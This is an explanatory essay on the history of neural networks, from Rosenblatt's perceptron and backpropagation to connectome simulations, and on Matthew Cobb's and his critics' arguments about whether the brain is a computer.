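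Rosenblatt's networks had several kinds of unit, but only the connections to the output units learned. In its textbook form, the rule for changing each of these weights is:

new weight = old weight + (target − output) × input

The target is 1 if the unit should fire and 0 otherwise, and the output is 1 if the unit does fire and 0 otherwise. The weights of active inputs go up if the unit wrongly stays silent and down if it wrongly fires. The weights of inactive inputs don't change, because those inputs are 0.

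Suppose a unit has two inputs, A and B, and must learn to fire when at least one of them is active (the OR function). Both weights start at 0, and the unit fires if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold of 1.

| Active inputs | Total | Output | Target | New weight of A | New weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
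| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After two corrections, the unit gives the right answer in all four cases. Rosenblatt and others proved more generally that if the threshold can also change, and some combination of weights and threshold does the task, the rule will reach one after a finite number of corrections. With a threshold fixed at 1 and weights that change in steps of 1, the unit above could never learn AND, which would need fractional weights such as 0.6 and 0.6.

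Some tasks have no solution to find. Suppose the unit must fire for one input or the other but not both, a function that logicians call exclusive or. Let the weights be a and b and the threshold θ. The four cases require:

- neither active: 0 < θ
- A alone: a ≥ θ
- B alone: b ≥ θ
- both active: a + b < θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, a + b must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. A single unit therefore cannot learn this task, however much it is trained.

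A second layer solves the problem. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and they connect to an output unit with weights of 1 and −1. The output unit has a threshold of 1. If only A or only B is active, it receives 1 and fires. If both are active, it receives 1 − 1 = 0 and does not fire. McCulloch and Pitts had already shown that networks could compute functions like this. The difficulty was getting a network to learn them, because the learning rule needs a target for every unit it trains, and the task supplies targets only for the output.

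Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT precisely described the limits of perceptrons in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They proved, for instance, that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each unit in its first layer receives input from only a small patch of the picture. They also suspected, without proof, that adding more layers would not help much. The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child* reports that Papert insisted they had only wanted to clarify what such networks could do, but that the book led most researchers to abandon the networks.

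According to Cobb, the excitement of the 1950s gave way to an "AI winter" in which funding dried up. Minsky and Papert's book probably contributed to this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in the 1970s the British and American governments also cut support for other kinds of artificial intelligence, including rule-based programs, which their theorems did not address.

### Backpropagation and the 1980s revival

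In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train layered networks by passing the error backwards to adjust each weight. Others had discovered the method earlier. It uses units whose output rises smoothly instead of jumping from off to on, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the result. Suppose the network's output is 0.4 too low, and two middle units feed the output unit with weights of 2 and −1. Multiplying the error by each weight gives 0.8 and −0.4, so the first middle unit should have been more active and the second less. The full calculation also allows for how sensitive each unit was to changes in its input at that moment. These figures take the place of the missing targets for the middle units, so a network can learn exclusive or from examples.

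Funding for neural networks also returned. In 1988 a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, suggested spending more than $400 million on them over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*.

Cobb told Inner Cosmos that people were most impressed that small networks could learn the past tense of English verbs and make mistakes like a child's. A network would produce "goed" even though its trainers had given it "went". In the best-known experiment, Rumelhart and James McClelland began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network started to put regular endings on irregular verbs it had previously got right, and then gradually recovered.

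This network had a single layer of adjustable weights and learned by a version of Rosenblatt's rule, not by backpropagation. Its success showed that even the perceptron could do more than people had assumed. It was weaker as a theory of how children learn language. In 1988 the psychologists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the network's errors began when the experimenters suddenly gave it many more regular verbs, and that children's vocabularies don't change so abruptly.

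Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, moved into neuroscience in the 1970s. He knew the Californian researchers behind this work, admired their networks and co-wrote a chapter for their 1986 volumes. But in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) called most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects". He objected above all to backpropagation. An axon normally carries impulses in one direction, away from the cell body. To follow the algorithm, a neuron would need to receive information back along its axon about the error at the far end and the strength of each synapse there. Crick thought this very unlikely.

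Crick did not dismiss the whole approach. In a recorded interview, he said that this type of computing was more like the brain than an ordinary computer is, but that nobody could yet be sure it would be useful. Christof Koch, his later collaborator, was more optimistic. In a National Academies Press book, Koch observed that more and more traditional neuroscientists were getting new research questions from network models, as long as the models reflected some of the biology.

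Cobb told Inner Cosmos that Crick was "clearly right" to demand biologically realistic models, and that although there are workarounds for backpropagation, "that's not the way it works". Few neuroscientists would defend the idea that errors travel backwards along axons, but the brain may have another way to make similar adjustments.

Researchers have since developed models that avoid some of the difficulties Crick raised. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if the error returns through separate connections with fixed random weights, which don't have to match the strengths of the forward connections. The method does much worse than backpropagation on difficult image-recognition tasks. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz described a network in which some units predict the activity of others and separate units signal the prediction errors. Each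 connection changes according to the activity of only the two units it joins, yet the result approximates backpropagation. Their network still needs matching connections in both directions and time to settle before it learns.

In 2023 Valerio Francioni and colleagues reported an experiment in which mice learned to rotate a pattern on a screen by changing the activity of a few chosen neurons in the cortex. Some of these neurons turned the pattern towards the target and others turned it away. Signals in a neuron's dendrites depended on which way it turned the pattern, and they predicted how its activity would change as the mouse learned. Backpropagation would require such teaching signals for individual neurons, but so would several rival theories of how the brain learns.

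## Where Cobb says the computer comparison fails, and what his critics answer

Cobb begins the part of *The Idea of the Brain* on the years since 1950 by claiming that for over half a century there has been "no major conceptual innovation" in the general understanding of how the brain works. Brian Hayes quotes this claim in his review for American Scientist and agrees with it. Neither man denies that the instruments have improved enormously, or that scientists now know a lot about perception and movement. But Hayes learned at seven that 7 × 9 = 63, and 63 years later nobody can tell him which of his synapses hold that fact, or whether it is stored in one place or spread over thousands of neurons.

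Other neuroscientists would dispute the claim, and Hayes gives them some arguments. His one serious complaint is that Cobb mentions several mathematical ideas without explaining them properly, and sometimes admits that he doesn't fully understand them. One of these ideas is the low-dimensional manifold. The activity of a hundred neurons at any moment is a point in a space of a hundred dimensions, but during a simple task the point often stays close to a surface with only a few dimensions. This suggests that scientists should study the joint activity of the population rather than what each cell signals. People can disagree about whether that is a major innovation. Cobb could reply that another candidate, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong, develops what Craik wrote in 1943. But Cobb has also become less sure of his claim. He told Inner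 Cosmos that he finished the book in 2019, after a decade in which the field seemed to have too much data and too few ideas, and that this might now be changing.

### The lobster's stomach and the maggot's stretch

Cobb's favourite example of how little anyone understands is a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives a lobster's stomach. The stomach grinds food, and the circuit gives it two rhythms. The neuroscientist Eve Marder has spent her career on these cells and knows which genes they express and which transmitters and hormones act on them. But according to Cobb, she cannot explain why they produce these two rhythms and not others that the models allow, or predict the effect of altering one component. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, he adds that one such circuit can produce very different behaviours, and that very different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

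Modellers have got further with the lobster than this suggests. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit for the faster rhythm, each with different cells or synapses. Hundreds of thousands produced a realistic rhythm. Modellers can therefore build a model that works, but too many models work, and two that behave alike in normal conditions may react differently when somebody changes a part.

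This is good evidence that listing a system's components doesn't explain it, but weak evidence against the computer metaphor. David Eagleman, the neuroscientist who hosts Inner Cosmos, pointed out to Cobb that large language models are just as hard to explain, although engineers put in every unit and connection. Cobb agreed that there are now "two completely inexplicable things". If a computer program can also be this hard to explain, the difficulty of explaining the lobster's neurons can't show that they are doing something other than computing.

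The maggot's stretch neuron raises a separate difficulty, because its firing frequency represents an amount rather than a one or a zero. But not all computers are digital. Analogue computers, which engineers relied on for decades, represent numbers with smoothly varying quantities such as voltages. The philosopher Daniel Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta’s The Brain Abstracted*, notes that neuroscientists now readily describe smooth changes in the activity of whole populations of neurons as computations. The maggot's graded signal is therefore evidence against the brain being a digital computer, but not against it being an analogue one.

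A single neuron is also far more complicated than one unit in a machine. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Comparing brains and machines unit by unit therefore badly underestimates the brain, though the same figure implies that a big enough network can do what a neuron does.

### The missing microphone

Cobb told Eagleman that if somebody removed the microphone from his computer, the podcast would be over, because no other part would rewire itself to listen through the camera instead. Brains can sometimes make up for a missing part. He described a woman who volunteered for a scan, which showed nothing on the left side of her brain, where most people process language, yet she spoke normally. Eagleman added that surgeons can remove half the brain of a young child with severe epilepsy and the other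 half will take over, although they rarely operate after the age of about eight. Some adults who lose language after a stroke on the left side get it back because the right side takes over. Doctors learned this from patients who had a second stroke, on the right, and lost language again.

Cobb concludes that machines and brains are "a different order of thing". Cajal made the same objection to comparing the brain to a telegraph, and Cobb supports it with newer evidence. But Cobb also says that complete recovery in an adult is very rare, and in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* he makes almost the opposite comparison, which suggests that the internet is more resilient than the brain. The internet is built to keep working when it loses key parts, he observes, whereas damage to particular areas can decisively disrupt some of the brain's functions.

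The microphone is also an odd part to choose, since it corresponds to an ear. People who lose the use of both ears go deaf, however flexible their brains are. A fairer test would be to damage the part of a machine that does the processing. An ordinary laptop would fail, but engineers can retrain an artificial neural network after deleting some of its units, and it may recover much of what it lost. Engineers have to arrange this recovery from outside, whereas a brain does it for itself as part of being alive. This difference matters more in Romain Brette's arguments, discussed below, than in Cobb's.

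### Wiring diagrams and Leibniz's mill

In 1974 the psychologist Stuart Sutherland imagined that scientists had a complete wiring diagram of one person's brain, the exact probability of transmission at every synapse, and everything else needed to simulate it perfectly. He argued that they would still not understand how the brain worked, and would "merely have succeeded in simulating its workings". Cobb traces the idea to the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz in 1712, though the famous version is in the *Monadology* of 1714. Leibniz imagines a machine that can think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception.

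In a 2026 essay on Cobb's book, also titled *The Idea of the Brain*, Tommy Blanchard objects that this argument seems "to prove too much". A visitor who walked through a gigantic computer without knowing any computer theory would see wires and magnets, but not which program was running, or that the machine could run any program at all. Yet nobody concludes from this that something other than the wires and magnets is responsible for what the computer does.

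Blanchard's objection counts more against Leibniz than against Cobb. Leibniz inferred that perception must belong to a simple substance and not to any machine, whereas Cobb infers only that a diagram needs a theory to go with it, and Blanchard agrees. Cobb also has evidence that connections alone don't determine what a nervous system does. Worms at the same stage of development change their synapses differently when they starve, and then behave differently. Human brains keep the same physical connections under anaesthesia, but the pattern of activity across them changes. A speaker on a 2025 panel, Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, guessed that researchers would struggle to read any memories even from a connectome of a whole mouse brain.

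However, the same thing happens with real computers. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording took a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor, with 3,510 transistors and a complete wiring diagram, and studied it as neuroscientists study brains while it ran Donkey Kong and two other games. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some that were essential to only one game. Each of these performed a basic operation that the game happened to depend on, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor. The methods revealed very little about how the chip processes information. Sutherland and Cobb are right that a map is not an explanation, but that is true of computers too.

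### Starting small

Cobb proposes giving up, for now, on a theory of the human brain. He would start with nervous systems small enough for researchers to establish which cells connect, which are active together and which influence others, and to test theoretical models against all three. He expects that applying the findings to people will take centuries. According to American Scientist, he expects understanding the maggot's brain to take 50 years.

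The maps have since improved faster than he might have expected. In 2023 Michael Winding and colleagues published the connectome of a fruit-fly maggot's brain, with 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. The following year a large consortium published one for an adult fly's brain, with almost 140,000 neurons.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map of the adult fly brain into a simulation. They gave all their model neurons the same electrical properties. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold, so it is fairly similar to the McCulloch-Pitts neuron that Cobb calls rubbish. They took the number of synapses between each pair of cells from the map, and used estimates of each cell's transmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted neurons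 that respond to taste in living flies and that the flies need to start feeding. It did this well despite ignoring nearly everything individual about a neuron.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues tried a different approach in the fly's visual system, also in 2024. Their map showed the connections among 64 types of cell but left many properties of the cells and synapses unknown. They assumed that the circuit's function is to detect motion, and trained a network with the same wiring to do that. The activity of the model's cells then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Cobb quotes the physicist Roland Meyerott, who wrote in 1946 that a wiring diagram would explain behaviour only in combination with a theory. In the fly study, the theory was a guess about what the circuit computes, and that guess came from the computer metaphor.

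The worm *C. elegans* has been a harder case, even though it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one by one, watched the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from what the anatomy predicted. One reason is that some neurons release small proteins that act on cells they don't touch, and a wiring diagram doesn't show those signals.

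These studies support Cobb's advice to work on small animals, since nobody could yet do this work in a person. They fit less well with his pessimism about wiring diagrams, at least for the fly. But each fly model covers only a few tasks, and none predicts what a whole animal will do next.

### Pumps, piles of parts and a cat that plays chess

Hayes disagrees with Cobb about whether the computer is only a metaphor. He thinks the brain is a computer "in the same way that the heart really is a pump". A heart has no motor or steel valves, but it is a pump because it moves fluid. Similarly, the brain contains no silicon and does not run Windows, "but the brain computes". Hayes adds that, unless something spooky happens in people's heads, the brain faces the same limits on what it can compute as any other machine.

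The comparison with pumping is less secure than it looks, because everybody agrees on what pumping is and can measure the flow, but people do not agree on what computing is. In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued that the whole quarrel comes from this disagreement. 王 (2026), in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), an essay for the Chinese business news site Yicai, sets out their two definitions. Computer scientists use the word "computer" for any physical device that could in principle compute everything computable. A brain qualifies, since a person with enough time and paper can follow any program, as Turing's human computers did. In everyday use, a computer is an artefact that works through its input step by step and produces an output, and a brain is obviously not one.

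If they are right, Cobb and Hayes can both be correct. The graded signals and rewired hemispheres that Cobb cites show that brains don't work like laptops, but they don't count against the broader definition. However, that definition is almost uninformative about brains in particular. It also covers quantum computers, and it doesn't explain how brains do anything.

Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist in Paris, does not accept the broad definition either. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) imagines an infinite pile of electronic components. Somebody could assemble them into a circuit for any computable function, so in theory the pile can compute anything, but it is not a computer because a user has no way to give it instructions. For Brette, a computer must be programmable. Networks of McCulloch-Pitts neurons can compute any logical function, but he argues that this does not make them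 computers, because somebody has to choose the connections.

In an excerpt from his book *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Brette rejects the ideas that evolution programs the brain and that the brain programs itself by learning. Genes specify proteins and constrain development, but they contain no list of synaptic weights. Programming also means writing instructions with a goal in view, and natural selection has no goals, so anyone who says literally that evolution programs the brain has slipped into intelligent design. As for learning, Brette replies that plasticity follows its own biological rules and can't produce just any result, which is why a cat cannot program itself to play chess. An engineer sets a model's weights before running its activity, whereas the weights in a brain change as part of its activity.

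This is a strong argument against calling the brain a programmable computer, but it doesn't refute Hayes's claim that the brain computes, because a pocket calculator computes without being programmable. The argument also creates a problem for Brette when applied to people. In 2022 he allowed that an educated person who carries out a list of instructions might "literally and trivially" be a computer, though a cat or a young child could not. The 2026 excerpt denies that a person can be a computer in any literal sense. The earlier view seems better, because people do follow instructions from others.

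Brette argues against the claim that the brain computes by distinguishing algorithms from laws. An algorithm reaches its result through a finite set of elementary operations. The planets obey laws, and although a computer can calculate their orbits in small steps, the planets don't take those steps. He thinks the standard equations for the nerve impulse, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, also describe laws rather than algorithms. Anyone who says that the brain runs algorithms therefore has to identify the elementary operations. That is a fair demand, but defenders of analogue computation will answer that computing need not involve such steps. They then have to explain why a brain computes and the solar system does not. Many say that the brain's states represent things outside it. Brette replies that this needs explaining too, since representations can be wrong in a way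 that voltages can't.

Romain Brette goes much further than Cobb. In an interview with the podcaster Paul Middlebrooks (2026), *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts*, he added coding, information and prediction to the ideas he says cannot explain cognition. Cobb, by contrast, calls the idea of a brain that models and predicts astonishingly powerful, and uses Adrian's frequency code as evidence against comparing the brain to a digital computer. According to 王, Brette attacked firing-rate theories as early as 2015, arguing that a firing rate is convenient for an outside observer to measure but may not be what has the causal effect.

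Brette prefers to think of the brain as a self-organising community of living cells. His recent experiments are on single-celled organisms, which avoid harm and change their behaviour with experience although they have no neurons. 王 doubts that this is an alternative, because a scientist who wants to study such a community must take it apart, and then it looks like a machine again. The essay also suggests that Brette's objections are aimed at the computer of 1958, with its numbered memory cells and its clear line between program and hardware, while today's AI systems are losing those features. This is only partly fair, because engineers can still copy or overwrite every weight in a language model, even if they can't say what most of them do.

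Cobb thinks that the computer metaphor may be worn out and that a new technology may bring a better one. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who began her career building computational models of cells in the visual system, according to *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026), gives less reason to hope for that in her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). As Burnston explains it, she thinks the brain is too complicated for any literal description, and that every theory of it simplifies it and hides something. The computer analogy lets scientists treat some events in a neuron as information processing and the rest as upkeep. This is useful, but people go wrong when they mistake the model for the brain and conclude, for example, that a computer with the right organisation would be conscious.

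Burnston admires Chirimuuta's book but objects that she assumes computation must proceed in algorithmic stages, and so ignores analogue computation. Burnston also objects to her flat statement that the real brain could not be a computer. If every description of the brain depends on a framework, so does this one, and she isn't entitled to present it as the plain truth.

The argument continues. On 2 December 2026, the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated on The Transmitter's podcast whether scientists should use the word "computation" for brain activity at all (The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, the podcast featured Nima Dehghani, who is trying to formalise how computation can arise in a physical system such as a brain (The Transmitter's *What makes computation possible in brains?*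 (2026)).

### Cobb on language models

In April 2025 Cobb told Quanta Magazine that AI systems "do not understand anything". He credited even a maggot with a kind of knowledge that computers lack, because it learns by interacting with its surroundings, and added that this makes maggots differ from one another. By August he was a little more hopeful. He told Inner Cosmos that neuroscience lacks ideas, and that language models might provide them if given all the connectome data, perhaps "without even telling us what the damn ideas are". In the same conversation he made fun of ChatGPT for miscounting the b's in "blueberry".

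AI systems have improved enormously since then, and now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The blueberry joke is out of date, but whether the April remark is too depends on what Cobb means by understanding. If he means the ability to use ideas correctly in new situations, a new proof is strong evidence that a system understands some mathematics. If understanding requires living among the things one knows about, as the maggot example suggests, then no proof could count as evidence of it, and Cobb would have to explain why that kind of contact is essential.

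Performance is much weaker evidence about whether the brain works like a computer. According to American Scientist, Cobb points out in his book that a computer may do the same task as a brain by different methods. Better evidence comes from comparing what happens inside the two. Ev Fedorenko's group at MIT found that artificial networks and human brains process sentences in similar ways, and Jenelle Feather, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that today's networks resemble parts of the brain more closely than any earlier model. Chirimuuta accepts that such networks predict the responses of visual neurons, but thinks nobody can follow how they do it. She suggests that scientists might have to settle for prediction and call that understanding. Burnston thinks she gives up too early, since researchers are already finding ways to break these networks down into simpler descriptions.

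Cobb's hope for language models runs into the same problem. If a language model predicted everything Marder's lobster neurons would do, but nobody could explain how it did so, then by Sutherland's standard Marder would have another simulation but still not the idea she is waiting for.

Eagleman expects language models to become the next metaphor for the brain, as young scientists grow up thinking about giant networks that give some words more weight than others. Cobb replied that in a way people had been making this comparison since the 1980s, when Crick complained that such networks were not biologically realistic. He accepted that Eagleman might be right, but wanted "a bit more meat on it".
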